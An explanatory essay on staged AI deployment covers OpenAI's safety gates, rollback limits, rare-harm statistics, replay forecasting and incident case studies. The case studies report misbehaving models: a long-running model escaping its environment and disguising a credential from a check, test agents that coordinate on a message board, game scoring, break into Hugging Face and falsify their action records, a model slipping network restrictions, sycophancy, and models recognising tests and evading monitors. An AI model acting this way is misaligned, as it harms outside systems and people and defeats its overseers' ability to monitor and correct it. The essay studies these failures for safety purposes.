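### OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and release

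OpenAI now requires safety reviews well before a model reaches customers. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that under the company's current procedure, *Managing frontier AI risk*, models and their safeguards must pass a review before they move to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | How OpenAI checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment, with no live internet access during training | Monitors track everything the most capable models do, and teams of models try to break out of the environment |
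| Staff use | The internet and company systems | Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's behaviour and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Public release | Outside users | OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines alerts from staff use, and outsiders test its most capable models |

A model's permissions expand greatly when it moves from research to staff use, because it gains access to the internet and to company systems. It makes sense to test the monitors as well as the model at this point, because a developer can only learn from staff use if it notices when something goes wrong. The developer also uses the alerts from this stage to decide on public release.

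OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also proposes a check during training. It calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Full safety cases remain a goal. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour not seen before.

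Three recent models had different results at these gates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards at this level. The company began the phased release on 3 September.

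OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it after it scored poorly on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. The company said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray, 2026). Cancelling a product a few weeks before its planned launch is fairly good evidence that pre-release tests can lead a developer to withhold a model.

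GPT-6.2 Astra passed in November with known weaknesses. In the OpenAI results that Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it more often left known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

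Mowshowitz argues that an unchanged score is a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. If he is right, comparing each model with a fixed earlier version isn't enough either, because a score of 90% from a model that often recognises when it is being tested would be weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same score from one that rarely does.

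Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also made a model's release depend on its dangerous capabilities. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a review of the safety case before an external launch if a model has reached certain "critical capability levels". It also extended the review to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, required the company to show that a new model was below a capability threshold or else apply stronger protections before deploying it. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, so it released the model with them that month instead of delaying the release until it had a clear answer.

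### Withdrawing a model

A model can become more dangerous after it has passed every gate, even if nobody changes its weights, because users may connect it to new tools or find better ways to instruct it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to be able to restrict a deployed model quickly. They call these restrictions deployment corrections, and most of them reverse an earlier stage of release. A developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove a function, forbid a high-stakes use, or shut the model down.

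In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of requests customers can make each hour. This makes it practical for them to build agents that run for long periods. Journalists then discover that some of these agents are helping to destabilise a small country's government, while others are trying to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for most customers, but exempts emergency services and other critical users that it approved in advance. It warns everyone affected and informs the authorities. It raises the limit again several months later, after identifying the culprits and improving its tracking.

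The company can respond this way because it already had a plan for this kind of problem, a team with the authority to act on it, and a list of customers that couldn't safely lose the service. O'Brien and colleagues also advise developers to write the right to impose restrictions into their contracts, and to arrange alternatives for customers who depend on the model. These arrangements let a developer act on a suspicion when it might otherwise wait for proof because a shutdown would do customers so much harm.

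A developer may still be reluctant to withdraw a model, because doing so can damage the company's reputation, reduce its income and expose it to lawsuits while a less careful rival keeps selling. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies and regulators agree on a common approach, which would reduce the disadvantage of acting first.

### Actions that rollback cannot undo

Restoring an earlier version of a chatbot repairs most of what the developer controls, although users may already have acted on bad answers. With an agent, more damage can remain. If a faulty agent has emailed 300 customers, deleted a folder and paid a false invoice, restoring last week's version will stop it from doing these things again, but the customers will still have the emails and the company will still have to recover its money. Lonkar makes the same point about rollback in general, which restores a configuration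 but can't undo an irreversible action outside it.

Lonkar counts an agent's instructions, memory, tools and the rules that coordinate them as parts of its configuration, as well as the model. If a developer restores the old weights but leaves the agent's memory unchanged, the agent may still rely on a false note that the faulty version wrote.

Stopping a model quickly helps, but the model will always take some actions before it stops. OpenAI's Control Room system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and the most capable research models also stop if Control Room becomes unavailable. If 1,000 copies of an agent each take one action every five seconds, they will take 7,000 actions in those 35 seconds, and more before anyone gives the instruction.

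Developers can make more of these actions reversible in advance. An agent can move files to a recycling bin instead of deleting them, or hold emails for ten minutes before sending them. It can also ask a person before making payments above a certain amount. These measures make the agent slower or less useful, so developers tend to relax them as they gain confidence. Permissions are worth staging separately from the number of users, because a thousand people using an agent that can only write drafts may put less at risk than ten people using one that can spend their money.

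### Open weights

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because none of the five corrections is easy to enforce on a model running on someone else's computer.

A developer can first run a model on its own servers for several months, study how people use it, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. But users on those servers work within safeguards that anyone who downloads the weights can remove, so the decision to publish them requires a different test. Before publishing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. It found that the copy still fell short of OpenAI's "High" capability threshold.

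That result applied to the training methods and tools that OpenAI had at the time. O'Brien and colleagues note that people may discover ways to improve a model long after its release. If someone finds a dangerous way to do so, a developer can restrict a model on its own servers the same day. If the weights are open, the developer can warn people and hold back the next model, but it can't do anything about the copies people already have.

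## How much can an early stage reveal?

A developer can restrict or withdraw a model only after noticing that something is wrong. A staged release is worth its delays only if the developer notices the problem while few people have access, which depends partly on how rare the problem is.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose a model causes some harm in a fraction *p* of its conversations, and that each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that *n* conversations include no case at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a stage ends without a case, the developer can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean result would be surprising. Statisticians usually take "surprising" to mean a chance of 5% or less, so the limit is the value of *p* for which

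(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The limit is therefore roughly

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. If 3,000 conversations pass without a case, the developer can be 95% confident that the harm occurs less than once in 1,000 conversations. The approximation is good when *n* is above about 30. For very small trials, the exact limit is better. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). With ten patients, the exact limit is 26%, while the rule of three gives 30%.

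Now take a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

| Conversations in the stage | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | Practically certain |

If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a developer who stops at 10,000 has more than a 90% chance of missing it. Over a billion conversations, it will occur about 10,000 times, which may be acceptable for a bad film recommendation but not for a wrong dose of medicine.

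A developer can also use the rule to estimate the risk of moving to a larger stage. After *n* conversations with no cases, the true rate could still be close to 3/*n*, so a next stage ten times as large could produce about 30 cases.

Detecting a change in how often a harm occurs takes more data than detecting a single case. Suppose the old model causes a harm once in 100,000 conversations, and the new one causes it six times in its first 300,000, when three cases would be expected at the old rate. Even if the rate hadn't changed, six or more cases would turn up about 8% of the time.

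### What drug trials miss

Drug companies have long had this problem, and they test new medicines in phases.

| Phase | Usual number of people | If nobody suffers a given harm, its rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | 1 in 7 to 1 in 33 |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | 1 in 100, with 300 people |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |

These limits are somewhat optimistic, because some participants usually take a placebo or an older drug instead of the new one. Even if all 3,000 people in a large trial took the new drug, the trial would have about a three in four chance of missing a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. That harm would then affect about 100 of the first million patients.

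Regulators therefore learn a good deal after approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites a 2017 study in *JAMA* by Downing and colleagues, which found that about a third of the new medicines approved by the US regulator from 2001 to 2010 later needed a significant safety action. Most often this was a new boxed warning, the most serious kind. The review also cites an earlier finding that only half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

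Later safety actions are more common among cancer drugs that received accelerated approval, though the two counts use different definitions. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports safety actions for 36 of 52 such drugs from 2011 to 2020, with a median of 2.2 years to the first action. Most of these actions added to the ordinary list of warnings, and safety problems led to the withdrawal of only two drugs. So a safety action doesn't necessarily mean the regulator should have waited, since delaying a useful drug also harms patients.

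The rule of three applies only when no cases of a harm are observed, and many harms also happen to people who never used the product. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who had inhaled a painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the researchers could have concluded that the rate was below 1 in 417. But they expected about 16 liver problems in a group of that size, so they added comparison groups. An AI developer who wants to know whether a chatbot makes people depressed also needs a comparison group, because some users would have become depressed without it.

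AI developers can collect observations far faster than drug companies. A service with a billion conversations a day reaches 300,000 in about 26 seconds. But this speed helps only if the harms are visible in the conversations and somebody checks for them.

### What a larger sample does not fix

When a medical trial finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Studying more patients does not make the search more thorough or the follow-up longer.

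Some harms take time to appear. A person who slowly comes to rely on a chatbot instead of friends may show no sign of it in the first month, and adding another million users during that month won't reveal the harm any sooner.

Other harms appear only when many people use a product at once. Suppose a navigation app finds a shortcut through a village, and the company tries the new route on 1% of its users. Fifty extra cars a day pass through, and nobody minds. After full release there are 5,000, and the village is jammed. Even a year-long trial at 1% would not have revealed the problem.

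Early users may also differ from later ones. Suppose a harm occurs once in 1,000 conversations with teenagers and never with adults, and teenagers account for 1% of public use. The overall rate is one in 100,000, as in the earlier example. If the developer admits only adults to the early stages, it will never see a case, however many conversations it collects. If it admits a typical mix of users, 300,000 conversations will include about 3,000 with teenagers. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups. If the harm appears in none of those 3,000 conversations, the developer can conclude only that the rate among teenagers is probably below one in 1,000.

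People who plan to misuse a technology can choose when to start. A fraudster who knows that a developer watches its first users closely has good reason to wait until there are millions of others to hide among. A lack of problems in an early stage is therefore weaker evidence about deliberate misuse than about accidents.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose it recognises 99% of the developer's tests and misbehaves only in conversations it doesn't recognise as tests. Out of 300,000 test conversations, only 3,000 could then reveal the problem. A clean result would show that the harm is rarer than about one in 1,000 real conversations, not one in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, a clean result shows nothing about real use. Developers usually don't know what share the model recognises, so they can't simply correct for this. This is an argument for giving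 a small number of real users access instead of only running more tests.

### What experts think of staged deployment

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey on 27 ways of reducing risks from the largest AI models, which 76 of the 303 invited experts completed. They rated each measure against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and threats to public health and safety such as chemical or biological weapons. In the survey, staged deployment included releasing a model in stages through an API before publishing its weights.

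Several experts thought staged deployment would catch problems early and give developers time to adapt their safeguards. Others objected that some risks emerge only with a larger or more varied group of users, and that bad actors could wait for the full release. Individual experts added that limited access could create inequality, and that a stage that missed a major risk could give false assurance.

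Staged deployment was not among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommended as priorities. Those eight included outside audits before release and the reporting of safety incidents, and each was in the top ten of more than 40% of the experts. The experts may still have considered staged deployment useful, since they could choose only ten measures. Incident reporting would make a staged release work better, because the developer would hear about more of its mistakes.

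The survey records opinion, and it asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, so few are likely to have run a staged release themselves.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* introduced a way to learn some of what an early stage would reveal before that stage begins. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the details. The researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another AI model checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing the results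 of a web search or producing hateful content. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave once released. After the release, the researchers count the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out business customers, API users and chats with attached files, so the results cover only part of what people do with OpenAI's models.

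The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the usual tests did so in seven.

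The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories and no better overall. Rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in eight of those. Large changes are what a developer most needs to know about, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will have them.

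The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's launch in March. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts in April, after the launch but before looking at the results, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to those results.

The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The method would still have revealed that calculator hacking existed. The behavior first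 appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search found it when they later simulated that model's release.

The replayed conversations were also much harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests were. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests. A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently in one, but replaying real conversations seems to avoid much of the problem.

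Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model invent the responses the agent's tools would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model saw pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the second model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

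### What the replays would miss

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million replays. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes even more data, because a single odd reply is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues searched 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and assumed that they would notice a new type if it appeared at least ten times. They could therefore rule out only new types more common than about one in 35,000, whereas the rule of three would have suggested one in 233,000.

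Old conversations also can't show what people will do with new abilities. If OpenAI had replayed conversations from before GPT-3, it would have found hardly anyone asking for medical spam, because earlier models wrote it badly. The method tests only one reply at a time, so it misses harms that build up over weeks as a user and a model respond to each other. The automated checker also relies on the model's written reasoning to spot some kinds of deception, and it would miss them if a future model's reasoning became harder to read.

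OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers. Williams and colleagues therefore also tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough for a rough outside check on a company's claims.

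### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so every question has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. They measure the probability for each test question, look at the ten highest, and work out how quickly the worst probability rises as the number of questions grows. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability for a question so risky that only one in *n* is as bad, they expect that

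−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where they estimate *C* and *k* from the test. Suppose the worst question in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 100 million tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 tries. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase, the worst question in 10,000 will succeed once in 100 tries, and the worst in 100,000 once in ten. A developer could therefore expect trouble after release even though no test question had yet produced a harmful answer. Testers don't need 100 million tries to measure such small probabilities, because they can calculate the chance of a particular answer directly from the model.

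Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 questions to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 questions was to produce harmful output, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to show that a severe harm is rare enough to accept. Most of these tests also measured only the chance of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words.

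The method assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask after release, so it doesn't account for misusers who adapt. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. The step from a test to billions of real questions is much larger, and nobody has checked the forecasts over that range.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of a harmful answer to a single question with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the model would need. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers often, collect some, and calculate how much less likely the original model is to give each one. For example, if the altered copy gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give those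 answers, the original's rate is about one in 10,000.

Their results also show that a single try can be misleading. They put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them on one try, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Wording also mattered. In one case, the model's chance of giving harmful advice on spreading xenophobia was about one in 8 million, but rose to 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings. A developer who precisely measures the risk of one question may therefore still know little about the risk of the same request worded differently.

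This method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack. It also depends on an AI judge to detect harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single replies from fairly small models, not on long conversations or agents.

A developer who knows how often a failure occurs still needs to know what it looks like to prevent it. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to produce realistic examples of rare behaviour with little compute. The researchers first collected a billion replies from a very small model to see what its rare replies looked like. They chose behaviour that a simple program could recognise, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. Even for such behaviour, no method was accurate while using little compute. Instructing the model to misbehave took little compute, but the results differed from its natural misbehaviour.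 Training it on real examples worked better, but the researchers had to find those examples first, and each example of the rarest behaviour took about 100,000 replies to find.

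## What have staged releases of AI caught and missed?

Methods like these estimate failures in advance. Developers have also had real failures at nearly every stage of access. For five that happened between April 2025 and September 2026, it is fairly clear what went wrong and how long the response took. Three of the five happened before any customer had the model.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

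OpenAI began releasing an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI tested a model update before releasing it but missed that it was sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the test results on ability and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version while the rest kept the old one, those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' vague concerns and released the update.

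A larger A/B test would probably have misled OpenAI in the same way, because the test measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had made a similar mistake in training when it started rewarding the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

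By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of them until Sunday, about five million people would have had the flattering version, and they would probably have complained enough for the company to notice.

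The rollback could not undo anything people had done on the model's advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful and delusional statements. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* relays Rolling Stone's accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. Such cases had begun before the update, though, and nobody seems to know how many it added.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good. It also learned how many people were now asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Sycophancy is still common. In May 2026, Willison's *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* quoted Anthropic's finding that its Claude models were sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance. The figure was 25% for conversations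 about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI evaluated its long-running model before giving staff limited access, but it had designed those evaluations for models that worked for shorter periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when a restriction blocked them, while the long-running model often kept trying.

Against instructions, the model publicly posted an entry in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment before it could post. OpenAI notes that six later record-setting entries cite that entry. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

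In a different task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and disguised a credential so that an automatic check would not recognise it. It described this openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so anyone who read the whole record could see what it was doing. But OpenAI's existing safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

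OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session until the user has looked at it. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine, but the command timed out. When OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, staff had been using the model again for several weeks, and the company had observed no serious circumvention in that time.

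This is the best example of a limited stage working as intended, although OpenAI doesn't say how many staff had access or how long the model misbehaved before anyone noticed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the same day, OpenAI's investigators connected its own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These agents had no users. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that it never intended to release. To find the most the models could do, it ran them without many of the protections that customers' versions have. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

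Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alert of 27 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the service as a message board, and agents reaching the internet |
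| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 4 to 8 July | The service fails under the agents' activity. OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to erase the messages, and resumes testing. Agents set up a new board |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents find exposed credentials and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
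| 19 and 20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI let outsiders study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models independently, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

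Most of these agents were working on tasks that had accidentally been made impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. The agents soon learned to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they had found the answers, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the program worked. The break-in did not improve their scores.

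Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway because they thought it would help the group.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Axios, they also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had used credentials they found to get into four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had put some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI could deactivate the research model and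 replace exposed credentials, but neither step retrieves data already copied.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and had begun to contain it before OpenAI got in touch. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents that staff used, but it did not run those monitors on this evaluation. It estimates that the system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. Both figures come from studying an incident OpenAI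 already understood, so the same safeguards might do worse against a new kind of misconduct.

There was some reason to leave the safeguards off, since a developer can't measure a model's full hacking ability while preventing it from hacking. But testing without them may be riskier than giving customers the finished product, and it needs stronger containment.

### Two pauses and another escape

On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also began requiring monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

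The new arrangements were tested on 20 September, when a research model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

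In Collingridge's terms, OpenAI had cut the time to discover a mistake from weeks to minutes, but the time to correct it was still much too long. The 35-second halt that OpenAI described in November is meant to speed up correction. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it fixed the gap and tested its defences, and it decided to replace the model with one from a new training run.

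### Grok's image editing

The social network X did not limit access in this way when it added image editing to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit pictures other people had posted, without their permission. Users told Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

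On 9 January 2026 X restricted Grok's image functions on the network to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then cause the harm, but the harmful function remained. On 14 January, about three weeks after the button appeared, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened one on 26 January. Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images of people from Grok in later tests.

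People could have foreseen this harm, because a reporter for The Verge had found in August 2025 that Grok's video tool would produce topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift. A trial with 1% of users might still have produced about 30,000 images, instead of three million, and it would have revealed little more than a few hours of testing by hostile users could. It would have been better to remove the function before release. X could withdraw the function afterward, but it could not withdraw the copies that people had saved.

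### Were the errors small, visible, prompt and reversible?

The number of users was a poor guide to how serious an error was. The Hugging Face break-in was possible without any users because the agents could reach other companies' systems. The number of users did matter for the GPT-4o update and Grok, since each additional user could be harmed or harm someone else.

Most of these errors were easy to see once someone looked in the right place. Grok posted its images in public, and OpenAI's agents wrote down what they were doing, often bluntly. Sycophancy was harder to see in the test results because it raised the main measure. Wijk and colleagues checked transcripts from the Hugging Face records and found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of them. The falsifications were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program. But if agents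 do this more often, a developer will find it harder to learn from its mistakes.

Developers took longer to act on a problem after seeing it than they took to see it. An OpenAI team saw the message board about two weeks after the first note, but the company took nearly eight more weeks to begin stopping the evaluation for good. The people who handled the July outage did not know what the team had seen in May. Similarly, a warning never went out before the Three Mile Island accident. More testing wouldn't have helped much in either case. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run. Under these rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

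Each developer could restore or disable its own system within days, but it could not control what had already left that system, whether that was bad advice, a training method, private code or a sexualised picture of a stranger.

### Which cases become public

Users could see the flattery and the images for themselves, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI said it was responsible. Outsiders know about the long-running model only because OpenAI chose to write about it, and a developer has an obvious motive to publish a story in which its safeguards worked.

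The bias can also be in the other direction. Suppose a developer catches 15 of 20 serious faults at an early stage and the other five reach the public. If it writes about only one of the 15, outsiders will count one success in six cases, or 17%, when the true rate is 75%. If it reports all 15 and the public notices only two of the other five, the rate will appear to be 88%. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the count is too high or too low.

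Some incidents emerge late. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics in June 2026, and that the authorities learned of it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. EconoTimes reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns at least 80 escapes from testing environments. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release. A count of incidents that starts at a product's launch would miss all of these.

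Outside investigators help, but the developer sets their terms. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They had six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, though they say they noted every important removal. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The explanation of why staff missed the signs in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. METR now wants investigators to be allowed to interview staff, run the models themselves and search the training data for similar incidents, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

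There is also no comparison group, because no developer has released the same model in stages to one population and all at once to another. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet safety standards. The delay may have prevented serious harm or only postponed a useful product, and outsiders cannot tell which.

### A success or a near miss?

OpenAI thinks the case of the long-running model supports iterative deployment, because limiting access let it find and fix the gaps before more people used the model. This is a reasonable reading, since real use revealed behaviour that the evaluations had missed, and OpenAI found that models that improved on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use. Simulated deployment might now find some such failures earlier, but somebody still has to know roughly what to look for.

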